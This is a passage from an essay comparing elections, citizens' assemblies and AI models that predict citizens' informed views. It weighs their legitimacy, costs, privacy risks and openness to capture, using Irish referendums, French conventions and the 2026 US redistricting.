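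A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended changes to the articles on the family and on women's "life within the home". The government rewrote both proposals, and voters rejected the new versions in March 2024.

| | What the assembly recommended | What voters saw | Voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, and not only families based on marriage | Recognise families founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships" | 67.7% |
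| Care | Replace the article on women in the home, and oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | Replace the article, and have the state "strive to support" care that family members give one another | 73.9% |

The care proposal replaced an obligation with a commitment to try, and it left out care in the wider community. The family proposal introduced the term "durable relationships", which critics said nobody could define. Some campaigners for disabled people opposed the care wording because it promised too little, while other voters wanted no change at all. Both groups voted No, so the result can't show whether the assembly's own wording would have passed.

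A referendum let citizens block a decision but not amend it. A voter who wanted a stronger duty of care could either vote no and keep the 1937 article about women in the home, or vote yes and accept the weaker proposed text.

### Two complaints about a model

Citizens who think a model has misjudged their views can say so, and anyone can check by asking them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes this check easy. An AI interviewer talks to each person for about 45 minutes, and a language model predicts how strongly they support a proposal. A chart then shows their predicted position among everyone else's, and they can correct it by clicking a button labelled "Disagree with prediction?". The predictions matched people's stated positions 82 percent of the time. At that accuracy, 180,000 predictions would be wrong on each question in a region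 of a million adults, but anyone who looked at their own prediction could correct it.

A citizen may object, "That is not what I would think". Asking him can't settle whether he is right, because his denial may come from the ignorance that the model is supposed to correct. He can still dispute the facts about him in the data, or the choice of which traits to hold constant.

He could also study the question. Suppose he reads about home nursing for a month and still prefers beds. The invented equation for home nurses gave him an 82 percent chance of preferring nurses at the highest score. It therefore implied that 18 in 100 people like him would still prefer beds, so his case alone is hardly evidence against it. Showing that the equation is wrong would require many people like him to study the question and far fewer than 82 percent of them to prefer nurses.

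The calculation replaces the answers even of people who got full marks on the test. In the same example, a worker with full marks counts as 0.73 of a vote for nurses and 0.27 for beds, because the equation replaces each person's answer with the probability for someone of that background. If she wants beds, most of her vote still goes to nurses, although she has no ignorance to correct. Across many people these errors should largely cancel, so the total may still be right. The modeller could easily fix the problem by keeping the actual answers of people with full marks.

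In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object to any claim that a calculation has found the people's will, because such a claim makes the result "impervious to contestation or change". They would use AI summaries of opinion to inform public debate, but oppose making them binding.

### What European law covers

European law is much more useful for correcting a wrong record than for challenging a wrong extrapolation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected. The driver could use this right to fix his date of birth, and probably a false statement of his present opinion. He would struggle to prove that an estimate of what he would think after a month's study is inaccurate. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person,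 but this probably would not help him, because choosing nurses over beds is a policy for the whole region.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For election systems, they now start on 2 December 2027.

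A chatbot designed to change how people vote would clearly fall under this entry. A model that calculates the election result is a harder case, because it would certainly influence the outcome, but the legislators were mainly concerned about interference with voters. The region's hospital model wouldn't be covered, because the region isn't holding an election or a referendum. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but the complaint would be about how someone built or used the system. Winning it wouldn't establish that the driver would have preferred beds.

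### Is there a reasonable objection to modelled democracy?

Ahlstrom-Vij judges his proposal by a test from the philosopher David Estlund, under which a political system isn't legitimate if anyone can reasonably object to it. Estlund used the test to argue against giving educated people extra votes, because people could reasonably suspect that educated voters share biases. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks modelled democracy passes because nobody loses the right to take part, and he answers the main objections.

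If someone objects that modelled democracy abolishes voting, he replies that voting matters as a way of making government follow people's preferences, and that the model does this better. He answers the charge of paternalism as he answers Caplan, by arguing that votes affect everyone else. If someone suspects a hidden bias, he replies that no electoral system is certain to reflect the popular will, since ordinary elections suffer from low turnout, technical faults and partisan district boundaries. He concludes that anyone who rejects modelled democracy because it might contain an unknown bias would have to reject every electoral system.

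That last reply works against a critic who demands certainty, but the driver could ask for less than that, just a way to find any bias. After a disputed election, rival parties can recount the ballot papers. Statisticians can rerun the equation, but nobody can check its result against the votes people would have cast with full marks. If a critic points out a specific omission, Ahlstrom-Vij would build a better model. But his own three models of the Brexit vote differ by almost four points, and the data can't show which one is right.

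He also relies on the regret people feel when they discover they backed a policy by mistake. They feel worse about their own support than about a stranger's support for the same policy, and he takes this as a sign that they acted against what they really wanted. This evidence is persuasive because people have learned something and confirm the correction themselves.

In a modelled election, the correction takes effect without anyone having to learn anything. In the Brexit example, the main model's shift would have turned a win for Leave into a win for Remain. A Leave voter who asked why would hear that he would have regretted his vote if he had known more. He can reasonably object that he lost because of a regret he doesn't feel, so modelled democracy fails Estlund's test. Ordinary elections may fail it too. Brennan, for example, thinks people have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions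 made by incompetent voters. But after an ordinary election, the loser can still persuade other voters, and their votes will be counted as cast.

### Do losers accept the result?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent." A government that lacks it may face refusal and unrest, but having it doesn't prove that a decision was fair.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022, *Scaling Up?*) tested it in a survey experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. Participants said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then read an invented account of how Ireland decided the question. In every account, their side lost. The table shows how much each procedure raised their ratings, on 0–10 scales, compared with a decision by parliament without an assembly.

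| Procedure | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, with its advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, with its advice overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

All participants were on the losing side, so when the assembly's recommendation was followed, the assembly had also recommended against them. They accepted defeat a little more readily in that case, when other citizens had studied the question and reached the same result. If the assembly had taken their side and been overruled, they were about as willing to accept the decision as if there had been no assembly. It made no significant difference whether politicians or voters overruled it. Most of the increase in acceptance came from citizens with low trust in politicians.

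Governments overrule citizens' assemblies often enough to matter. Germann and colleagues cite the French government, which rejected 53 percent of its climate convention's recommendations and changed another 37 percent.

People who take part in an assembly may accept defeat more easily. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a study of a June 2023 assembly whose losing members accepted the result. But most citizens will never be members, and a survey of 15 Western European countries found that people's support for assemblies varied with whether they expected a result they liked (Pilet et al., 2023). *Effect of Accumulated Losses on Perceptions of Legitimacy* reports that repeated defeats can make people believe the system is rigged even when the procedures are democratic. Modelled democracy might carry this risk for poorer and less educated voters,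 because the model would change their stated views the most at every election.

There is much less evidence about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* reports an experiment with 572 people that compared decisions by EU politicians, by AI systems and by both together. Participants considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide, the most open to citizens.

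Ahlstrom-Vij expects losers to accept a modelled result because a long interview would make them feel heard. Fulay and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and telling them each time that the majority had voted the other way. Some had first talked to the AI interviewer, some had explored the chart and listened to other people's recorded stories, some had done both and some neither. The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but it didn't significantly raise their trust in the process or their willingness to comply. The study is small, and participants believed a majority vote had decided the matter, so they might react differently to a modelled result.

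The chart raised participants' trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, even though the researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen the profiles on each chart so that average support matched the announced defeat. If the region judged its hospital model by whether residents accepted the outcome, it could mistake their acceptance for evidence that the model was reliable.

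## What does each method cost in money and attention?

Governments publish what they spend on elections and citizens' assemblies, so the money is easier to compare than the attention. Canada's federal election of April 2025 cost an estimated C$570 million, including refunds to parties and candidates for some of their campaign spending, according to Elections Canada's *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (2025). That is roughly C$20 for each of the country's 28.7 million or so registered electors. Being ready for an election costs extra. For the 2021 election, Elections Canada put the cost of running it at C$489 million and the cost of readiness at another C$128 million.

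An assembly costs much less in total but far more per person taking part. France's convention on the end of life brought 185 citizens to Paris for nine sessions and cost €4.7 million, according to a French Senate finance report. The organisers had budgeted €3.05 million. Meals, hotels and travel for the citizens took 32 percent of the spending, and outside facilitators took another 30 percent. A climate convention for the Grenoble area seated 150 people and cost about €0.5 million. Members who live nearby don't need hotels, and 30 of the local authority's staff volunteered to help the facilitators.

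| Event | Cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian election, 2025 | C$570 million | 28.7 million registered electors | C$20 |
| French convention on the end of life | €4.7 million | 185 members | €25,400 |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | €1.5 million | 99 members | €15,200 |
| Grenoble climate convention | €0.5 million | 150 members | €3,300 |

The Irish total comes from a parliamentary answer by the prime minister (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3*, 2025), and the number of members comes from Kildare Nationalist's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. The March 2024 referendums that followed this assembly cost about €21 million, 14 times as much as the assembly itself, according to a ministerial estimate (Oireachtas, 2024). Nearly all of that money paid for polling stations, counting and postage. The 2025 presidential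 election was similar, with about €22 million advanced to local returning officers (Oireachtas, *Electoral Process*, 2025).

Official totals are rough and incomplete. In Oireachtas (2019), the Irish government reported spending €2.34 million between 2016 and 2018 on the assembly that discussed abortion. Its 2025 answer gives €2.05 million for the same assembly. Neither figure includes the members' time, because the state refunded their expenses but didn't pay them for attending or for missing work. France pays assembly members about €80 a day, or €10 an hour for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 100 people who each gave 60 hours would earn €60,000 in total, about 3 percent of what the Irish assembly cost. Almost all of an assembly's budget goes on bringing people together and helping them work.

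The French figures also allow a rough estimate for a deliberative poll. Meals, hotels and travel came to about €900 per citizen per session. At that rate, hosting the 526 voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas would have cost about €470,000, not counting moderators, briefing papers, surveys or a control group.

### Computing is cheap until everyone has a model

The main costs of a study that models people from interviews are the interviews and the computing. Language-model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Two hours of conversation at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens. The model processes the whole transcript to predict one person's answer.

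Suppose, for illustration, that the provider charges €1 per million tokens. Asking models of 1,000 people one question would take 24 million tokens and cost €24. Asking models of 10 million people would cost €240,000. At €10 per million tokens it would cost €2.4 million, more than the Irish assembly on gender equality cost. A developer could save money by asking several questions each time the model reads a transcript, or by shortening the transcripts. Predicting an idealised view would cost more than predicting present opinion, because the model would also have to read the evidence.

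These sums leave out the value of the interviewees' time. If an hour is worth €10, two-hour interviews with 10 million adults would use €200 million of their time. Interviews with 1,000 people would use €20,000, which is still far more than the computing for one question costs.

### Hours of attention: an illustration

This example uses invented round numbers. A country has 10 million adults, and its government takes 300 important decisions in a four-year term. Under elections, each adult spends three hours per term following the campaign and voting. Under sortition, a separate assembly of 100 people spends 60 hours on each decision. The third method builds a model of every adult from a two-hour interview. The fourth does the same for a random sample of 1,000 adults.

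| Method | Citizens' hours per term | Hours per decision | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 30 million | 100,000 | 10 million people, 3 hours each |
| 300 assemblies | 1.8 million | 6,000 | 30,000 people, 60 hours each |
| Model of every adult | 20 million, before updates | 67,000 | 10 million people, 2 hours each |
| Model of a sample | 2,000, before updates | 7 | 1,000 people, 2 hours each |

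Modelling each person therefore takes two thirds as much of citizens' time as the election and 11 times as much as the assemblies. The comparison with the election assumes that each voter spends three hours on it. If voters spent only one hour, the interviews would take twice as much time as the election. Shorter interviews might be enough. Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when they removed four fifths of each transcript, and if 24-minute interviews worked as well, the total would fall to 4 million hours, which is still more than twice what the assemblies take.

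The sample is by far the cheapest, but it doesn't represent each person individually. The retired bus driver has a one in 10,000 chance of being included. If he isn't, no model represents him, though the result may still describe the public well, as a good poll would.

The total hours also don't show how carefully people study an issue. An election takes 100,000 hours per decision, but that is only 36 seconds per voter, too little to study hospital funding. The assembly takes 6,000 hours, but each member spends 60 hours reading, questioning experts and arguing. In an interview, the driver describes what he already thinks and learns nothing about home nursing.

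Real assemblies can take more time than in the example. *Les temps de l'enfant* (Charbonnier, 2025) describes a French convention on how children's time is organised, in which 133 citizens deliberated for 21 days. At eight hours a day, that is over 22,000 hours of citizens' time on one subject.

### Staff, experts and politicians

The count of citizens' hours leaves out election workers and members of parliament. Canada's election employed more than 230,000 workers. In proportion, a country of 10 million adults would need about 80,000. If each worked one 12-hour day, the total would be 960,000 hours. A parliament of 300 members working 2,000 hours a year would add 2.4 million over a four-year term. Together, these workers and members would put in more hours than all the members of the 300 assemblies, but the state pays them and they chose the job.

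Assemblies need staff too. The French convention used 27 facilitators and coaches for 185 citizens, and the same ratio would give an assembly of 100 about 15. Working 60 hours each, they would add 900 hours of staff time to each decision. Assemblies also have to recruit their members. Ireland's assembly on drug use invited 20,000 households, according to drugsandalcohol.ie. Doing the same for 300 assemblies would take 6 million letters per term, in a country of 10 million adults. Each assembly would also need experts, and the few people who understand hospital funding can't give evidence every month.

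Politicians still have work to do after an assembly gives its advice. The drugs assembly made 36 recommendations, and both houses of the Irish parliament set up a joint committee to discuss them before the government would respond, as a minister explained in Oireachtas (2024).

Of the three methods, an AI model may be the hardest for public bodies to staff. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that they lack the technical staff to buy, test and audit AI tools even for summarising what citizens say. They come to depend on private suppliers, write contracts they can't enforce and seldom use their right to inspect the software. He is writing about tools that support discussion between real people, but a model meant to predict what people would think if they were informed would need at least as much checking.

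### What gets cheaper with more decisions

An election takes about the same money and time whether the winners make 30 decisions or 300, so the amount per decision falls as the number rises. The same is true of interviews if the model can reuse them. If the country made 600 decisions instead of 300, the election would take 50,000 hours per decision and the interviews about 33,000. The assemblies would still take 6,000, because each new decision needs new members. On these figures, interviewing everybody would take less time than assemblies only if the country made more than about 3,300 decisions per term.

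| Method | Costs that more decisions spread out | Costs that each decision repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Polling stations, counting, campaigns, voters' time | Legislators' and officials' work on each bill |
| Assemblies | A permanent office, trained facilitators | Recruitment, travel, experts, facilitation, members' time |
| Model of each citizen | Interviews, software, data security | Computing, evidence for idealised views, checks and corrections |

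A permanent office lowers the cost of an assembly only slightly. The French convention saved about €0.3 million by using at least five of its host's staff as facilitators at each session. The host, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, had a total budget of €34 million in 2025, which also covered its other work (CESE, 2025).

Interviews go out of date. The driver might retire, move house or lose his wife, and any of these could change what he wants from a hospital. Interviewing every adult for another half hour in each of the term's remaining three years would raise the total from 20 to 35 million hours, more than the election takes. Even addresses are hard to keep current. When Canada's 2025 campaign began, only 87.8 percent of electors were on the register at their current address, although Elections Canada had sent about 181,000 letters since the previous election asking people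 to confirm or correct their details.

Checking the model's predictions takes additional time, which doesn't fall at all. If each adult spent one minute checking the prediction for each decision, adults would together spend about 167,000 hours per decision, and each would spend five hours over the term. Schneier and Sanders suggest a proxy that prompts people only when its prediction is uncertain. This would save time only if the model's uncertainty estimates identify the predictions that are likely to be wrong.

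### Mistakes and their repair

Every method produces errors, and finding them takes work. In the Canadian district of Terra Nova–The Peninsulas, the Liberal candidate led by 12 votes before a judge-supervised recount, which the Conservative won by 12. In Terrebonne, Quebec, the Liberal candidate won a recount by one vote. Election staff had printed the wrong postcode on some return envelopes, and the post office sent one voter's ballot back. The losing candidate went to court.

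These repairs took the time of judges, lawyers and counting staff, but they were possible because the ballots existed on paper. Errors in a model are easier to ignore and harder to find. In Weinberg's invented example, 15,000 people comment on health policy in three languages. An AI summary merges many Spanish speakers' worry about care for undocumented residents into a general heading about access, and reports agreement where people had split over rural clinics and urban hospitals. Neither the organisers nor the participants can easily see these mistakes. To find them, somebody would have to read many of the comments, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

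### Privacy

Election officials need to know that a person is entitled to vote, but they never learn how that person voted. In 2025, Canada's chief electoral officer left 822 ballots out of the official result to protect that secrecy. An office in British Columbia had mistakenly kept these postal and other special ballots, which came from voters in 74 other districts. He could have changed the rules to let staff count them before the results became final, but some districts had only one such ballot, and counting it would have revealed that person's vote. The ballots couldn't have changed the result in any district.

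An AI model of a citizen's views needs the political opinions that a secret ballot keeps private. A two-hour interview about someone's life may also reveal their illnesses, debts and opinion of their employer. Schneier and Sanders warn in AI Frontiers that AI proxies won't work if people have to worry about hackers. The damage from a leak would also outlast a decision about, for example, hospital beds, because people can't take back what thieves have copied. People who hold back in the interview for fear of a leak protect themselves but make their models less accurate.

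An assembly exposes far fewer people, since only its members have to discuss their views with strangers. Modelling a sample of 1,000 people instead of all 10 million limits the risk in the same way. If the interviews are reused, people give up privacy once for several decisions, but the recordings have to be kept for longer and more people have a reason to want them.

### Practice in politics

The hours citizens spend on politics also have value, because people learn politics partly by taking part. Voting is habit-forming, according to Elections Canada's own research, and people who vote in the first election open to them are more likely to become lifelong voters. The weekend in Dallas seems to have had a related effect, since its participants followed the next campaign more closely than the control group did.

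Schneier and Sanders worry that AI proxies could weaken people's capacity for self-government through disuse. Following Aristotle, they hold that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having preferences that software could find. They accept that some skills are safe to lose, such as driving a horse and buggy, but doubt that self-government is one of them. No country has used such proxies for long enough to test this concern.

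If they are right, the loss would eventually harm the model as well. It would learn the driver's views from an interview, but he would have formed fewer views because software had been deciding for him. Assemblies give 30,000 people intensive practice in each term of the example, but they leave out the other 99.7 percent of adults. Elections involve everyone, but they also provide little practice, at three hours in four years.

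## Who can steer the outcome by designing the process?

Suppose a nursing company wants the region to choose home nurses over hospital beds. It may not need to bribe the people who decide if it can influence the rules they work under. Before an election, its allies on the council might move a district boundary so that a hostile councillor loses her seat. If an assembly will decide, the company might get its own expert onto the list of speakers. If the region uses an AI model, adding a few lines about the merits of home care to the model's instructions might be enough. The company would then have captured the decision even if officials counted every vote correctly.

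The table lists the main choices that can change a result in this way. No binding AI system exists, so the rows on AI describe what one would involve.

| Method | Design choice | Who makes it | Can outsiders see it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | District lines | A legislature, commission or court | Yes, maps are public | Through courts, a referendum or a new majority |
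| Elections | Who may vote and stand | The legislature | Yes, though the effect takes research to measure | Through courts or a new majority |
| Elections | Campaign money | Donors, within legal limits | Only where donors must declare gifts | Not after the vote |
| Elections | News coverage | Owners and editors | The coverage, but seldom the reasons for it | Hardly |
| Sortition | Remit | The authority that sets up the assembly | Yes | Only if members may change it |
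| Sortition | Witnesses and briefings | Organisers | Yes, if they publish the list | Members can ask for others |
| Sortition | Facilitation | Hired facilitators | Hardly, since small groups often meet in private | Hardly |
| Sortition | Drafting | Members, with staff and lawyers | Only if organisers publish the drafts | Members can amend before the final vote |
| AI model | Data about citizens | The authority or its contractor | Each person can see his own file | Each person can correct facts |
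| AI model | Base model, the general system underneath | The supplier | The name and version, and more if the model is open | By changing supplier |
| AI model | Meaning of "informed" | A minister, council or modeller | Yes, if they publish it | By running the model again |
| AI model | Traits held constant | The modeller | In a regression, yes. In a language model, hardly | Easily in a regression |
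| AI model | Rule for adding people up | The modeller | Yes, if they publish it | Easily, if someone keeps the individual estimates |
| AI model | Updates | The supplier | Only if it announces them | Only if the old version still exists |

### Lines on a map

Moving district lines can change who wins even if no one changes their vote. Suppose a state has 500 voters in five districts of 100. Party A has 260 supporters and Party B has 240, but B controls the legislature and draws the map. It packs many of A's supporters into districts that A will win anyway and spreads the rest thinly over the others. The table shows A's votes in each district under two possible maps, before and after eight voters per district switch from B to A.

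| Map | A's votes | Seats for B | A's votes after the switch | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70, 70, 40, 40, 40 | 3 | 78, 78, 48, 48, 48 | 3 |
| Greedy | 88, 43, 43, 43, 43 | 4 | 96, 51, 51, 51, 51 | 0 |

Under the cautious map, party B keeps three of the five seats with 40 percent of the vote. Under the greedy map, it wins one more seat in a normal year but loses every seat in a bad one. Americans call drawing district lines for party advantage "gerrymandering", and they call a gerrymander that backfires a "dummymander".

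US states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to do it early so that the party could win five more seats in the House of Representatives. Republicans in eight states redrew dozens of districts, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*. A Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 helped them in the South by weakening legal protection for majority-black districts. California's Democrats responded with a map designed to win five Republican seats, and the state's voters approved it. The title of ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026) suggests that the contest looked settled five months before the election.

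The vote on 3 November 2026 went differently. The results below combine the list of seats in The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* with those in NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026).

| State | Party the new map favoured | Seats targeted | Seats gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | Republican | 4 | 0, with one race uncalled a day later |
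| Ohio | Republican | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | Republican | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | Republican | 1 | Undecided until a runoff, with Republicans the favourites |
| California | Democratic | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | Democratic, after a court ruling | 1 | 1 |

In Texas, Republicans began the year with 25 of the 38 seats, hoped for 30 and finished with 24, according to CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*. The Associated Press estimates that Trump would have won more than 54 percent of the 2024 vote in all but one of the redrawn districts that Republicans targeted. That is normally a fairly safe lead, but many of the Latino voters who contributed to it moved to the Democrats.

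New district lines also make it harder for voters to judge their representative. About three in five adults in Monica De La Cruz's new Texas district had not lived in her old one, so they couldn't reward or punish her for work she had done for other people. De La Cruz lost, but Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat whose district was about two thirds new, won.

The maps did make a difference. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats, but Republicans won several more than they would have under the 2024 maps, according to Rakich (2026) in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* North Carolina's delegation went from ten Republicans and four Democrats to eleven Democrats and three Republicans, barring recounts. RedState, a conservative site, quotes a calculation by Rakich in *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026).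 If every Democratic margin had been five points smaller, Republicans would have won ten of the state's 14 seats, even though Democrats would still have led by about nine points nationally.

A margin shrinks by five points when 2.5 voters in 100 change sides, so half of North Carolina's seats depended on that small a share of voters. The maps failed in a year when Democrats led nationally by about 14 points, and the same lines will apply in 2028 and 2030 unless somebody changes them. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Kosuke Imai, a Harvard professor of government and statistics, said before the vote that gerrymandering reduces competition even in a year when the party that drew the lines is unpopular enough to lose seats.

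### Who votes, who pays and who broadcasts

A party in power can also choose its voters more directly. In *The Power of the Multitude*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg lists voter identification rules and bans on voting by people with criminal convictions among the tools incumbents use to tilt elections. Supporters usually defend these rules on other grounds. Bagg accepts that some may do more good than harm, but they deserve suspicion when they help the people who wrote them.

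Money works less predictably. Advertising in the race for North Carolina's 1st district cost well over $50 million, and the Democrat whom the new map was meant to unseat kept his seat. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, said after his win that his opponents had spent $26 million trying to beat him. But election results can't show how money affected people who never ran because they couldn't raise any. Landa and Pevnick argue that this bias is inherent in elections, since candidates have to stand out, and standing out takes money, time or fame.

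Control of the media is even harder to reverse, because a court can throw out an electoral map but can't undo a year of news coverage that hardly mentioned hospitals. Media owners influence what voters hear, how they understand their choice and which issues they think matter most, as Boston Review explains in its account of Guerrero's argument.

Some of these weaknesses depend on the type of election. If voters choose between party lists and each party gets seats in proportion to its votes, a mapmaker gains much less by redrawing districts, and nothing if the whole country is one district. But someone still has to decide what share of the vote a party needs to win a seat.

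### What restrains a party in power

Bagg defends elections by arguing that other systems would let rulers entrench themselves more easily. If a country promoted its leaders on merit, for example, the people at the top would decide what counted as merit and could fill every level with their allies. Bagg accepts that most voters know little about politics and that governments gerrymander when they can.

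He names three restraints on a party that has to face elections. It knows that its opponents may win and do to it whatever it does to them, so both sides can gain by respecting limits. Organised opponents can resist through any courts, states or chambers that the ruling party doesn't control. And many people, especially lawyers and journalists, believe in the rules for their own sake.

Fear of retaliation didn't stop Texas from redrawing its map. In response, California redrew its own, Maryland's voters made it easier for their Democratic legislature to do the same, and New York's Democrats have taken a first step towards redrawing theirs. Each side now has a reason to expect the worst of the other. Belief in the rules didn't stop either party, which fits Bagg's own warning that polarisation weakens that belief.

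Organised opposition did better. Democrats found candidates and money for districts drawn to defeat them. In Missouri, courts blocked the new Republican map and voters then rejected it. This evidence supports a modest version of Bagg's claim, because elections didn't prevent the attempt at entrenchment but did give opponents a way to defeat it, at least when public opinion moved far enough.

### From ignorant voters to captured officials

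Guerrero argues that the trouble with elections starts with voters' ignorance. Voters can't tell which solutions would work or whether their representatives are delivering them, so representatives gain few votes by trying to solve problems. They are then free to serve whoever can do most for them, and wealthy interests can offer campaign money, friendly coverage and jobs. As a result, problems go unsolved whenever the solutions would hurt those interests.

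A lottery would break this chain by removing campaigns and giving members time to learn what voters don't. To protect that learning, Guerrero suggests that organisers might pick experts at random from a database and that advocates might qualify by collecting signatures and endorsements. An assembly of experienced members would oversee both. He also proposes measures against rewarding members with jobs after they leave. According to a reply in Boston Review, an elected legislature could adopt the same measures. This objection is fair, so his case for lotteries has to rest on the kinds of capture that elections create.

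Guerrero argues that advertising can easily make a candidate likeable but gives a person picked by lot little guidance on how to write a law. Landa and Pevnick think he exaggerates the difference. Energy companies would still want the public to doubt climate change, because the members chosen by lot would come from the public. Wealthy groups could also promote a broad ideology, recruit people to it, lobby those selected and celebrate the ones who helped.

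Their main objection is that lotteries are not necessarily less open to capture than elections, even though only elections add the cost of winning office. Under both systems, rich groups can shape public opinion, and officials have some freedom to serve themselves. Lotteries are sure to be less open to capture only if these shared problems do equal harm in both systems, and officials who never face voters have more freedom to abuse their power. In invented units of harm, elections might score 3 for the cost of winning office, 2 for shaped opinion and 2 for officials' freedom, or 7 in total. A lottery that scored 0, 2 and 6 would be worse, at 8.

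Nobody has real numbers, because no country has a legislature chosen by lot. Landa and Pevnick conclude only that there is no good reason to be confident in lotteries. They also point out that changing the length of terms only changes who poses the danger, because short terms favour civil servants and long ones favour lobbyists. A training programme for new members wouldn't remove the danger, since someone has to run it and decide what counts as relevant.

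Controlling the agenda is another way to steer the outcome. Boston Review asks who would have the money and staff to write the proposals that Guerrero's water chamber would choose among. An industry that feared stricter rules could submit many harmless proposals to crowd out the one it disliked. The chamber would also poll citizens who had attended five day-long discussions of the final proposals, and few people without a stake in water policy can take a week off work. A citizen who cared about all twenty chambers would need an organisation that shared her priorities and had the staff and money to follow the chambers for her, which, the review observes, is a political party.

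### Writing a law or judging a contract

In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg compares elections with rule by the knowledgeable. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he argues that the danger of capture under random selection depends on the task. Random selection blocks some routes to capture because nobody can influence who gets picked, ordinary people have no political career to protect, and they don't share the blind spots of a political class. He thinks these advantages would be lost if randomly selected citizens made laws.

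A law on home nursing affects taxes, housing, immigration and the training of nurses, so members of a legislature chosen by lot would need years of training to judge it independently. Whoever designed that training could steer them. Shorter terms would make members rely on facilitators even more. Giving each chamber one subject wouldn't help much, because somebody would still have to decide whether water matters more than schools, and facilitators or officials would make that decision out of public view. Parties also set agendas, but more openly. Bagg expects that facilitators in a legislature chosen by lot would become powerful political figures whom every lobbyist would try to win over.

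His alternative is the citizen oversight jury, which would work much like a trial jury. Suppose the region awards its nursing contract and a rival firm or a patients' group complains. A jury would meet for a few days, or a few weeks at most, to decide only whether the officials favoured the company at the public's expense. The accusers would have to meet a standard of proof fixed in advance, and each side would present its own case. Since both sides would be openly partisan, no one could steer the jury while posing as neutral.

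The review might be automatic for every merger or defence contract above a certain value, or a complaint might trigger it. The jury might overturn the decision or only send it to a judge for further examination. For a defence contract, the law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier manipulated officials, while for a merger, showing harm to the public might be enough. Bagg reasons that people can often recognise a clear violation of the public interest without agreeing on what the public interest requires. For example, experts who disagree about the best way to auction radio frequencies would still agree that bribing the auctioneer is wrong.

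Bagg would make service compulsory to avoid the bias that comes from volunteering. Guerrero would not compel people to serve in his legislative chambers, because he thinks nobody can be forced to serve in good faith. Both positions make sense, since a few days on one of Bagg's juries is a much smaller burden than three years in one of Guerrero's chambers.

A jury with a narrow question is harder to steer, but legislators would still decide which contracts it may examine and how strong the proof must be. A government that expected complaints could set the standard of proof so high that no accuser ever met it. The richer side could also hire better advocates. But opponents can read and attack a standard written into law, unlike a facilitator's influence on a private discussion.

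### The French Climate Convention

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had the kind of open-ended task that worries Bagg. President Emmanuel Macron announced it after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020. The government set the target, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, and left the citizens free to decide how to reach it in a spirit of social justice. A governance committee planned the sessions, technical experts advised the working groups, and lawyers helped turn ideas into draft law.

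Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and other researchers watched the sessions and reported in 2022 that the organising bodies contributed a good deal but the members kept their freedom of choice. They also found that the agreement reached inside the convention won little support among the wider public.

The researchers' first finding is milder than Bagg's argument might suggest, but it doesn't refute him. He is writing about bodies with the power to decide, whereas the convention could only recommend. The observers also couldn't know what the same 150 people would have proposed after hearing different experts.

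The government had more influence after the convention ended than the organisers had during it. Macron had promised to pass the members' proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149. According to a count cited by Germann and colleagues, only about one in ten eventually survived intact. In February 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

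No rule required the government to keep its promise, so a company that disliked a proposal could ignore the 150 members and lobby a ministry instead. How open an assembly is to capture therefore depends on what happens to its report as well as on how the report was written.

### One setting for every citizen

A modeller has more room to steer the outcome than a facilitator does, and fewer people see it happen. Ahlstrom-Vij published all three versions of his Brexit model, although they gave different estimates of the Remain vote. Someone less scrupulous could publish only the version he liked. If each of ten facts about a person could reasonably be modelled as either staying constant or changing with learning, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible models. In a close contest, some of these will probably favour each side, and the modeller could reasonably justify any of them.

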